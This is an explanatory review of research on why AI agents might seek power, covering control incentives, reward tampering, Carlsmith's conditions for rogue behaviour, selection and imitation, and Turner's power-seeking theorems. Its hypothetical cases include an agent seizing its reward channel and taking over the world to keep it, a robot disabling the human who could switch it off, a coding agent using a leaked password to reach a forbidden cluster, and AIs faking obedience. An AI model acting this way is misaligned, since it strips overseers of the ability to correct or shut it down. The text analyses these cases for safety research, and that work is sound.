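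$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

for some decision *d*. On the left, *X* behaves as if the agent had chosen *d*, while everything else stays as it would be under the optimal policy. If the expected utility changes, the agent's influence over *X* is a tool for getting utility.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision permits this incentive if and only if an unbroken path of arrows runs from *D* through *X* to *U*. Their example is a system that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks:

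$$\text{posts} \rightarrow \text{user's opinions} \rightarrow \text{clicks}$$

Because of this path, the system can have an incentive to change people's opinions, for instance by showing posts that stir strong emotions and make clicks easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, and controlling them would be useful, but no arrow leads to them from the choice of posts. The system has no control incentive over those original opinions because it can't change the past.

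The designers could reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the *original* user would make. The system then couldn't earn more reward by changing the user's opinions, but it would still have a reason to offer posts people like.

The criterion is best at ruling incentives out. If the diagram has no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numerical values, but a path means only that an incentive is possible, and the diagram doesn't measure its strength. The designer also has to know which arrows belong in the diagram. The definition concerns what would benefit an optimal policy, which is different from an agent's reasons for acting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses this difference to separate control incentives from intentions. A habit perfected by training could satisfy the definition without any planning.

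### Planning with an arrow missing

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned the criterion into a way of training agents. The designer marks some part of the world as "delicate", meaning that its desired state is hard to specify and that it is easy to harm deliberately. The designer then removes the arrows in the model that lead from the agent's actions to the delicate part, and the agent evaluates its actions in this altered model.

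In their smallest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. A short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent could barge the person into the river, which brings no reward in itself, and then take the short path. The relevant part of the diagram is

$$\text{action} \rightarrow \text{person's position} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

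and the person's position is the delicate part. Removing the first arrow, and holding the position at its present value, gives these predictions:

| Plan | Reward in the true model | Reward in the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Barge, then take the short path | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

In the altered model, the person is still on the path after the agent barges into them, so the short path stays blocked. The same maximising procedure that chose barging now chooses the long path, even though barging carries no added penalty and the search is just as strong.

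The agent's model includes the person's position and how it affects the reward. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path and collects the 10. The model omits only the agent's ability to change the person's position. This makes the world-model view more precise. To seek power, a planner needs to represent the link between its actions and a source of power, and knowing that the source exists isn't enough.

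Farquhar and colleagues describe this change to the world model as a change of objective, under which the agent ignores any reward that reaches it through the delicate part. They show that the agent takes the same actions under either description, so an experimenter who saw only its choices could not tell whether it failed to represent an opportunity or represented it and gave it no weight. The same problem affects much of the dispute over whether knowledge or motivation is the source of power-seeking.

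A system can also cause an effect by accident after its incentive to cause it is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in a simulation where recommendation systems compete and users grow more interested in the topics they see. Users' preferences drifted less, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are mostly harmless.

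Such a gap would also be hard to keep in a general-purpose system. A system that learned its own model from experience would observe that people move when it barges into them, and would probably restore the missing arrow unless its training prevented this.

### Would an AI's model contain our kinds of power?

In the work discussed so far, designers decide what the world model leaves out. Wang (2025), in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?*, considers the case where nobody does. Wang argues that the usual case from instrumental convergence rests on the unstated assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will model the world much as people do. Without that assumption, it is unclear whether such systems would pursue money, political influence or any other familiar form of power.

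The content of a system's world model might affect which kinds of power it can use. For example, a banknote is useful only because other people accept it, so a system that modelled people as moving objects, with no beliefs or promises, would have no use for one. The same system might find and exploit some regularity in how people or machines behave that no human has a word for. Wang concludes that the standard arguments for catastrophe are weaker than they look, and that there may be dangerous kinds of power that nobody has listed.

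Language models are an awkward case for this argument. They learn from human writing, and representing ownership, passwords and who gives orders to whom helps them predict the next sentence of a contract, a heist novel or a resignation letter. A system built from such a model would start with most of the concepts people use to think about power, along with many descriptions of how people got it.

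That reply is strong for current language models but weaker for other systems. It gives no reason to expect human concepts in a system that learned only from sensor readings or video. Even a language model may acquire new concepts if it later learns mainly from the results of its actions, and these could affect its choices more than the concepts it learned from text.

Wang's argument also applies better to money and official positions, which depend on human conventions, than to electricity, which does not. Two accurate models might divide up the world in different ways and still both predict that a computer stops when somebody cuts off its electricity. A system with an alien model could therefore overlook the stock market and still have reason to protect its energy supply, if it modelled its own hardware accurately.

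As a remedy, Wang proposes *world model alignment*, which means aligning an AI's model of the world as well as its values. A system that shared human concepts would seek power in ways people could more easily recognise, but if the world-model view is right, it would also have the information it needed to do so.

### Guessing what the reward means

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explicitly assume this kind of knowledge in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Their agent has to learn its goal from observations. For example, if a supervisor enters a cleaning robot's score on a tablet each evening, every score the robot has received fits both the hypothesis that its goal is a clean kitchen and the hypothesis that its goal is a high score arriving from the tablet. If the robot gave itself a high score in a dirty kitchen, the result would fit the second hypothesis,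 which no observation can ever refute.

Cohen and colleagues first assume that a sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about how its environment works at least as well as a person does. This is how the idea about the tablet gets into the robot's model. Next they assume that the agent plans under uncertainty, weighing what it could gain by finding out more against what it would lose. This gives the robot a reason to test the idea, provided it would lose little by testing and has no strong bias towards the meaning its designers intended. Their remaining assumptions are about opportunity, namely that the agent has a rich enough set of actions and can usually beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

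Under these last assumptions, tampering with the tablet could lead to catastrophe. An agent that controlled its reward would want to keep that control, which it could lose if people took the tablet back. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) observes that if an agent took over the world and neutralised everyone who could threaten it, the agent could secure the highest reward from then on. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

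As the world-model view would predict, a robot that cannot generate the right hypothesis never considers the tablet as a target, however well it plans. But a robot that had the idea and did no planning would have no reason to act on it. The argument also assumes that the robot cares about whatever its reward turns out to be. A person can know exactly how pleasant a drug would feel and still refuse it, and a robot might similarly understand the tablet perfectly and go on cleaning. Cohen and colleagues avoid this possibility by analysing an idealised agent that pursues whatever the evidence shows its goal to be.

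Some of the remedies they discuss target planning instead of knowledge. Myopia shortens the agent's time horizon, so a takeover with a distant payoff is no longer worth the effort. Imitation learning trains the agent to copy people instead of searching for whatever brings the most reward. With either remedy, the robot could still know all about the tablet.

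## The view that several conditions are needed together

Cohen and colleagues needed assumptions about what their agent knows, how it plans and what it is in a position to do. Joe Carlsmith, writing at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a more general account of AI power-seeking that also relies on several conditions together.

In the 2021 report, Carlsmith concentrates on systems with three properties. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as hacking, engineering, persuasion or military strategy. It has *agentic planning* if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. It has *strategic awareness* if those models represent the effects of gaining or keeping power reasonably accurately. Planning and strategic awareness allow a system to notice a reason to seek power. He includes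 advanced capability because a clumsy system could try to seize power without threatening anyone.

Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether a system could say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also plan using the model of the world behind those answers. MuZero plans with a model it learned itself, but that model covers only games. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also plan, but with models of routes and traffic that are too narrow to pass the test. A language model might answer both questions well and still fail if its answers don't affect what it does.

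### Being able to plan and acting on a plan

*When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) has a longer list. In it Carlsmith discusses "rogue" behaviour, which means gaining or keeping power in harmful ways that nobody intended, and sorts its conditions into three groups:

| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Agency | The AI can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out. A plan drives its behaviour in the case at hand. It sticks to the plan long enough to finish. Its search includes a rogue option. |
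| Motivation | It cares at least a little about some outcome in the world. Its time horizon is long enough to get the power and then use it. |
| Incentives | All things considered, its best rogue option looks better to it than its best alternative. |

The simpler views leave out the difference between being able to plan and being guided by a plan. A language model can write a business plan on request without the plan guiding its own behaviour, and a person who can organise an expedition still eats crisps out of habit. If a researcher asks a model for a plan to take over a company and it writes a good one, the researcher learns that it can plan, but very little about what will guide it when it works for that company.

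### Taking the conditions away

Suppose a coding agent has a long computation to run. It is allowed to use one machine, but a file it can read contains the password to a cluster of a hundred machines, which the owners don't want it to use.

Without strategic awareness, the agent plans how to get the most out of its own machine. It reorders the computation and frees up memory, but the password is just a line of text to it, so none of the plans it compares involves the cluster. A stronger search would only organise the computation better. According to the 2021 report, engineers would find it hard to preserve this ignorance in a system trained on internet text.

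An agent that is strategically aware but doesn't plan could explain what the password opens and why a hundred machines are better than one, but that explanation would have no effect on its next action. If it used the password anyway, it would do so for another reason, such as habit or imitation of engineers who had done the same.

Even an agent that can plan might not pursue power. It might decide to use the cluster and then drift into another task, like a person who resolves to go to the gym every day but soon stops. Or it might never think of using the cluster, either because the idea is contrary to its values or because it has overlooked something it would want to do. Someone fetching coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea if it came up. Carlsmith contrasts this person with a sociopath who would happily rob an elderly neighbour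 but hasn't thought of it. Relying on the second case is riskier, because safety then depends on a very intelligent system continuing to make a mistake by its own standards.

The agent might have every ability but care only about how much work gets done in the next ten minutes. If breaking into the cluster takes fifteen minutes, it gains nothing by trying. If breaking in takes two minutes, it gets eight minutes on a hundred machines, or 800 machine-minutes of work instead of 10. A short horizon therefore offers less protection as a system gets faster at acquiring and using power. Carlsmith makes the same point without the numbers, but still expects most large-scale power-seeking to take some patience.

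The last agent has all the abilities and a long horizon. It considers using the password and predicts that this would work, but chooses to stay on its own machine.

### What would make going rogue worthwhile

Carlsmith illustrates such a decision with an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. She puts her chance of success at about 50%. If she succeeds, she gets $10 million but must leave her normal life and hide in another country under a new identity. Her *satisfaction* is how happy she is to carry on with her job. Her *ambition* is how much she wants $10 million as a fugitive, which may be much less than she would want it in her normal life. Her *inhibition* is how much she minds the lying and stealing involved, and her *failure aversion* is how much she wants to avoid the outcomes in which the theft fails, some of which end in her arrest.

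Carlsmith gives no formula and doesn't assume that an AI strictly maximises expected value. Still, a crude formula helps show how the terms interact. If *p* is the chance of success and the initials stand for the four terms, all on one scale, she steals when

$$pA - (1-p)F - I > S$$

Let ambition be 100, failure aversion 60, inhibition 10 and satisfaction 40. At even odds, stealing is worth 50 − 30 − 10 = 10, which is less than her satisfaction of 40, so she keeps her job. At a 99% chance of success it is worth 88.4, and she steals, although her character hasn't changed. If her inhibition were 60 instead of 10, stealing at a 99% chance of success would be worth only 38.4, and she would stay honest. Thorstad, who wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, has a strong inhibition in this sense.

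The same arithmetic explains why the classic argument for AI takeover needs takeover to be easy and to have many possible routes. If takeover is easy, failure aversion hardly matters, and if there are many routes, the AI can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. Its ambition then needs to outweigh its satisfaction only slightly. In Bostrom's example, an AI that has to make a single paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that even a 1% chance of losing the paperclip in the attempt would make this plan much less appealing.

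A commenter under that essay argued that takeover might be the worse choice even when it is easy, because an AI that wanted paperclips could sell its services and lawfully buy an enormous number of them without fighting anyone. Another commenter replied that lawful methods can also end in disaster, for instance if AIs got legal permission for factories that boil the oceans. The AI in the first example is also accumulating wealth, so it is seeking power in the broad sense. The argument is therefore better evidence about which kind of power an AI would seek than about whether it would seek power at all.

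### Will useful assistants meet the conditions anyway?

Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default. Companies want AI that can run an experiment, finish a week-long coding project or manage a business, which requires making plans, acting on them and aiming at results. He thought the agents of early 2025 already did this, at least in weak forms. Tarsney leaves open whether a very capable AI must be an agent, but thinks people will probably choose to build agents, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour.

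Planning might also appear without anyone wanting it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a network can learn to plan internally under model-free training, even though the training only rewards it for acting well.

The argument from usefulness is fairly strong for planning and caring about results, and the spread of coding agents supports it. Carlsmith admits that it is weaker for a long time horizon. Hardly anybody needs an AI that tries to maximize profit over all time, and many jobs are over quickly. His examples of longer ones are helping a company grow for five years and managing a retirement portfolio. But an AI can complete a long task without having a long horizon, as Dreamer 4 did in Minecraft.

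A long horizon could arise by accident instead. An AI that learned to avoid harm might come to care about harm in the distant future, even though its designers had only the current conversation in mind. Carlsmith thinks this arguably happened to Claude in an experiment by Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The 2021 report also warns that arguments from usefulness have often been wrong. People have reasoned that AI will need an ability for a task because humans use it for that task. For example, writing complicated code once seemed to require high-level planning, but when the report came out, it was unclear whether the language models that wrote code did any.

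Carlsmith also concedes that people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that fail one or more of the conditions. Looking for hidden backdoors in code, or judging whether another AI's proposed action is suspicious, doesn't seem to require planning far ahead. This means that "by default" describes where commercial pressure leads, and people could decide to resist it.

Systems that are safe separately can lose some of that safety when combined. In Carlsmith's example, one program proposes business plans, another predicts each plan's effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would call the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the four pursues higher earnings on its own, but together they form a strategically aware planner that does. A person could take over one of these jobs as a check, at least until fully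 automated competitors became much faster.

### Power-seeking outside the standard case

Carlsmith says his list describes the standard case, and he mentions exceptions. An AI might come to value power for its own sake because gaining power had so often helped it during training. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores that tendency separately from seeking power as a means to other goals. In a more exotic case, an AI with a very short time horizon might help another AI take over because it suspects it is in a simulation that will reward it for helping. *Misalignment or misuse?* suggests that an AI that follows rules of thumb and does no planning could seek power to a dangerous degree.

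Such cases show that the conditions aren't necessary for every kind of power-seeking, but some of them are necessary by definition for the kind Carlsmith discusses. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an AI counts as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over.

The claim that the conditions are jointly sufficient has a similar problem, because it follows almost directly from how they are defined. An AI that considers a rogue plan, prefers it to every alternative and reliably does what it prefers will go rogue. Carlsmith says he tried to build predictions of this sort into his definitions. The list is therefore more useful for finding where someone could interrupt the process than as a hypothesis to test.

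Other lists give the abilities different roles. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats autonomy as necessary for losing control of an AI. It says that situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about oneself and one's circumstances, enables models to act more autonomously, which makes situational awareness seem more like a contributing condition than a necessary one.

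### Can anyone tell whether a network plans?

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the 2021 report, asked what follows if a system plans. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* contains his comments and Carlsmith's replies. Garfinkel sees planning as a way to improve a policy with simulated rather than real experience. A system could in principle learn by practice anything it could learn to do by planning. A chess program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen, whether or not it simulates anything.

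On this account, planning is dangerous mainly because it lets an AI practise unnoticed. An AI that had to learn to seize power by trial and error in the real world would alarm somebody long before it succeeded, but it might avoid this by rehearsing in a simulation.

Carlsmith replied that he cares whether a system decides what to do by modelling the effects of its actions, however it acquired that ability. He also doubted that practice could always replace such modelling. His example was arriving on a new planet and having to build a working car from unfamiliar materials before a deadline, with no chance to practise.

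Garfinkel and Carlsmith also disagreed about whether feedforward networks, in which information passes once through a fixed series of layers, can plan. Garfinkel couldn't see how such a network could, however large it was. Carlsmith thought it could run simulations internally and use them to choose an action. Since they disagreed about a whole class of systems, the definition evidently isn't precise enough to settle the question. Carlsmith lists unclear concepts in this area among the most likely ways for his argument to mislead.

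Garfinkel suggested looking for models that perform much better when they have more time to think. Researchers can measure this, and a positive result would be good evidence of some kind of search. A negative result would be less informative, because by Carlsmith's definition a network could do a small amount of planning in a fixed number of steps.

### Do incentives matter more than abilities?

Garfinkel's other example was a couch potato, who plays video games, runs the occasional errand, and considers going to the gym but stays in. This person plans and knows what money and influence can do, but shows little interest in getting more of either. Garfinkel doubted that the couch potato's behaviour depended on a fragile balance of powerful objectives, or that a small change to those objectives would make this person try to become a dictator.

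Carlsmith agreed that the couch potato is a strategically aware planner, but said that almost any couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. A couch potato who seems uninterested in power may just think that getting it usually takes too much effort. He thought the harder problem is to build something as harmless as a couch potato that also outperforms people at science, strategy and hacking, since it could gain many kinds of power with little effort. He acknowledged that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes, so greater ability at science need not bring much more power-seeking.

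In this exchange, Garfinkel has the stronger case on what explains the differences between agents. Nearly all adults can plan and know what money does, but few steal, so those who do must differ mostly in their motives and opportunities. The same will be true of AI systems once most of them meet the agency conditions. Carlsmith has moved towards this view, writing in 2024 that his earlier report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the detailed trade-offs an AI would face. Some newer tests take incentives into account, such as *SysAdmin* (2026), which uses tasks where power is helpful but not strictly necessary.

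Abilities still affect incentives, because an AI uses its world model to estimate its chances of success. An AI that overestimates its hacking skills may attempt a theft that is bound to fail, while one with a more accurate model would not attempt it. More knowledge can therefore reduce power-seeking as well as make it possible.

Incentives also change with opportunity, which makes them hard to test safely. In an overview of his later essays, Carlsmith describes the core problem of giving AIs safe motivations as generalisation from situations where going rogue could not succeed to situations where it could. The employee in the example would pass any number of honesty tests if her chance of stealing successfully were 50%, but would steal the first time it reached 99%.

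## The view that neither ability is needed

On the fourth view, an AI system could gain and hold power without foreseeing anything, if selection or training had kept the behaviour that worked or if the system was copying people who sought power. Biology has similar cases. A tree that outgrows its neighbours takes their light, although it plans nothing and has no model of the forest. Bacteria compete for sugar, and a virus uses a cell's machinery to make more viruses. Hens, which are not thought to have much foresight, form a pecking order that determines which of them eats first.

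### Selection without foresight

The lancet liver fluke, a parasitic flatworm, lives in the livers of cattle and other grazing animals. To get into one of these animals, it first infects an ant and takes control of the ant's body, making it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke presumably has no idea what a cow is, even though its behaviour looks strategic. The behaviour evolved because flukes that made their ants climb left more offspring. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses this case to argue that selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads one's own information, often at the expense of others, doesn't require selfish intentions.

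Natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated. Individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. The Price equation describes the result. If copies are exact, it reduces to

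$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where *z* is some trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. Any trait that goes together with leaving more copies becomes more common. Nothing in the equation stands for what an individual wants or foresees.

Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so built into daily operations that turning it off is a nuisance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the AIs in use are hard to remove. Each year users remove half of the easy ones but only a tenth of the hard ones, and replace them with copies of the survivors. The ratio of hard-to-remove AIs to easy ones then grows by a factor of 1.8 a year (0.9/0.5), so the hard-to-remove ones are in the majority after eight years, even if none of them has any representation of its off-switch.

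Selection has produced resource-taking in very simple software. The ecologist Tom Ray wrote Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how shorter programs that copied themselves faster came first, followed by parasites that needed other programs to reproduce, and then parasites of the parasites.

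Hendrycks expects competition between companies to have a similar effect on advanced AI. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will sometimes do better, and competitors will copy it. But he also expects such agents to use their intelligence to gain power, and lists planning ability and world models among the traits that will vary. Selection might therefore spread power-seeking by spreading good planners. The fluke and Tierra show that taking resources doesn't require planning, but they are weaker evidence about how an AI would outmanoeuvre people.

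Whether selection favours selfishness also depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or not letting them breed. People likewise decide which AI systems get successors. A clever AI could fake obedience to survive selection, but Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which copied themselves and competed without human control would be a grave danger.

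Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, are less reassured by breeding, because breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, and their tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt. They don't regard this as evolution yet, but think it could allow evolution to start.

### How reward reaches an earlier act

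A single system can also acquire power-seeking habits during its own training. These habits are hard to learn because gathering a resource rarely brings an immediate benefit. A cleaning robot that picks up a spare battery gains nothing from it until the first battery runs out. Working out which earlier acts contributed to a later benefit is called *credit assignment*.

One standard model-free method, temporal-difference learning, does this with nothing more than a list of numbers. The robot stores a value *Q* for each action in each situation, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow. After every step it adjusts the value:

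$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r + \gamma Q' - Q)$$

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, *Q′* is the stored value of its next action, and α sets how large the adjustment is. Suppose a job has three steps, in which the robot picks up the spare, carries it and swaps it in, and only the last step brings a reward, of 10. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and every value starting at 0, the values change as follows:

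| After trial | Pick up the spare | Carry it | Swap it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| Very many | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first trial, only the swap gains value. On the second, carrying the battery gains some because it leads to the swap, which now has value. On the third, picking up the battery gains some too. If leaving without a spare is worth 3, after five trials the robot prefers to take one.

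The robot only compares two stored numbers, 4.05 and 3, and never predicts that a battery will run out. Each number is a kind of forecast, since it estimates how much reward will follow, but the list is not a world model because it contains no information about what will happen or why. An important limitation of the method is that the robot must pick up the battery by chance, or for some other reason, before the method can credit that act with any reward.

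*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) suggests that this could happen on a larger scale. Many real tasks require resources, so training on them might consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring resources, even though no designer intended it.

### Locking up the ramps

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned in stages to lock up objects, as each team responded to the other. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams played in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders got a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers got the opposite. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it, so locking a ramp kept it from the other team.

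| Games played, roughly | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders push boxes together and lock them to make a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a loose box and "surf" on it to the shelter |
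| Later still | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the locking of the ramps to be the last stage, and the next two surprised them.

Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and nobody received any reward. The hiders therefore learned what to do in this phase from rewards that came later, as with the robot's battery. The training method was model-free. A second network, the *critic*, estimated future reward during training, but during play each agent acted only on its own observations and memory.

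These agents had no built-in planner, and they needed ten million games to find an answer to the ramps, which looks more like trial and error than foresight. The experiment can't rule out planning inside the network, as Carlsmith recognised, but it does show that agents can learn to seize resources without a designer supplying a planner or rewarding them for holding resources.

### Copying people who want power

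Language models could also pick up power-seeking by imitation, since much of the human text they learn from is about people who want power. To continue a story about a courtier plotting to take the throne, a model has to write the courtier's next move. If its output controls a computer or a bank account, an imitated grab for power can have real effects. A model can do this without a goal of its own, as long as it treats the situation as one in which such a character would act. This can also make it hard to tell whether a model that seeks power in a test is role-playing or doing something more serious.

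Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate. They also cite cases in which models adopted goal-directed personas. Cohen and colleagues discuss imitation as a remedy for power-seeking, but it can work only if the people being imitated don't seek power themselves.

Imitation is the least convincing of these cases against the need for a world model. A model can repeat a familiar line about seizing the throne with little information about courts, but it needs a good deal of information about guards, heirs and loyalty to write a plausible plot for a court that isn't in its training data. It may also have to work out which plan the courtier would choose, and it is hard to say how imitating a planner in this way differs from planning.

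### Intelligence without the drive

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, use the same biology to argue that AI will not seek power. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal survive but don't give it a drive to dominate. Natural selection gave our ancestors that drive. AI systems haven't been through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have it.

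The best evidence offered for this view is a comparison of male and female Asian elephants. Females live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain the difference in behaviour. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry makes a related distinction between the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every context, and the narrow goals of programmed systems.

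The standard reply is that instrumental convergence doesn't assume any such drive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued this to LeCun and Zador in an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He describes a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the chance of being switched off is *p* and the reward for the coffee is 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The best policy is therefore to press the button, although nobody gave the robot any desire for power or survival.

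Russell says this holds however small *p* is, but that assumes pressing the button has no downside. If it delays the coffee by one step, pressing is worth γ, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the chance of being switched off would have to exceed 1%. Zador raised a more realistic downside, that people might retaliate. These downsides affect how often disabling the human is worthwhile, but Russell is still right that the incentive doesn't depend on a drive.

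LeCun answered that a robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be stupid to leave out safeguards. He also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired drives, since otherwise orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, would try to dominate one another. Orangutans are weak evidence for this, because an animal that lives mostly alone may have little to gain from dominance and so no instrumental reason to seek it.

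Language models also complicate the claim that machines lack our evolutionary history. They didn't evolve as animals do, but they are trained on text written by humans, who did. A model could pick up patterns of dominance from that text without having evolved through competition for food.

Russell's example concerns the *best* policy, and a policy can be computed in any way. A robot that pressed the button by accident in training and earned more coffee rewards as a result could learn to press it out of habit. Russell's reply to LeCun therefore doesn't show that planning is needed either. Some later theorems replace the assumption of optimality with "retargetability", roughly the property that the same process could be directed at many different goals.

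### When the route to power changes

If the route to power changes, a system that relies on habit should fail, but a planner with an adequate world model should still succeed, as in the example of the robot and the unfamiliar fuel cell.

Evolved habits can fail when circumstances change. Eating things that look like jellyfish served green sea turtles well for millions of years, but *AI and the coming mental health zombie apocalypse* notes that they now also eat plastic bags. Trained agents can make similar mistakes. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents were rewarded for opening boxes, each of which used up a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the experimenters provided more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use. A planner that wanted to open boxes would have stopped, though one that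 had come to want keys for their own sake would not.

The hide-and-seek agents also had trouble transferring what they had learned. Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks and compared them with agents starting from scratch and agents trained to explore. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the tasks. But when they had to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had built shelters before. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the rest of the network to reuse. They had also reset the networks' final layers, so the result doesn't clearly show what the agents could have done immediately in a new situation.

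Passing the test is harder to interpret than failing it, because a model may also pass by relying on habits learned from varied training. For a model trained on much of the internet, it is hard to find a route to power that differs from everything in its training data.

Selection and reward can also adapt to change, but only through further trials. Hiders that had no defence against the ramps eventually found one. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. An individual bacterium may have no way to respond to a new drug, but if a few happen to survive it, their descendants can spread. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) observes that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox. Planning is therefore not necessary for large-scale or even adaptive power-seeking, provided there are many attempts and most failures don't end the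 process.

Planning matters more when attempts are few or a failure is final. An AI that gets one chance to escape its developers' control can't learn from being caught. Unless it was lucky or had learned something similar enough in training, it would need to work out beforehand what would happen. Garfinkel argued that trial and error would at least alert people to the problem, which is a good reason to worry more about planners as long as people can act on the warning. But a warning may not be enough to stop the problem, as with antibiotic resistance, which doctors noticed long ago and bacteria are still evolving.

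## What the power-seeking theorems assume about the agent

Russell's coffee robot does best by disabling the human, regardless of how it chooses its actions. Several theorems extend this reasoning to most goals an agent could have. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which proves that in many environments, the best policy for most goals keeps options open and avoids shutdown. The theorems don't list the abilities an agent needs, so readers have to infer them from what terms such as "best policy" require.

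### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner and colleagues use a *Markov decision process*, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine how likely each next state is. Each state has a reward, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted total reward.

They define the power of a state *s* as roughly how much reward an agent could get from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

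$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *V\** is the total reward an optimal policy earns starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward of *s* itself, and 𝔼 averages over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which stops it growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

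Suppose an agent can either enter shutdown, where it stays permanently, or go to a hub. From the hub it must move to one of three end states, where it also stays permanently. Every state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The POWER of shutdown is 1/2, the average of one draw. The POWER of the hub is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. The hub therefore has more POWER at every value of γ.

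Whether it is worth going there does depend on γ. If *h* is the hub's reward, *m* the highest reward among the three end states and *d* the reward of shutdown, the hub is the better choice when

$$(1-\gamma)\,h + \gamma\,m > d$$

Since *d* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that this holds equals the average of the left-hand side, 1/2 + γ/4.

| γ | Share of reward functions that favour the hub |
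|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% |
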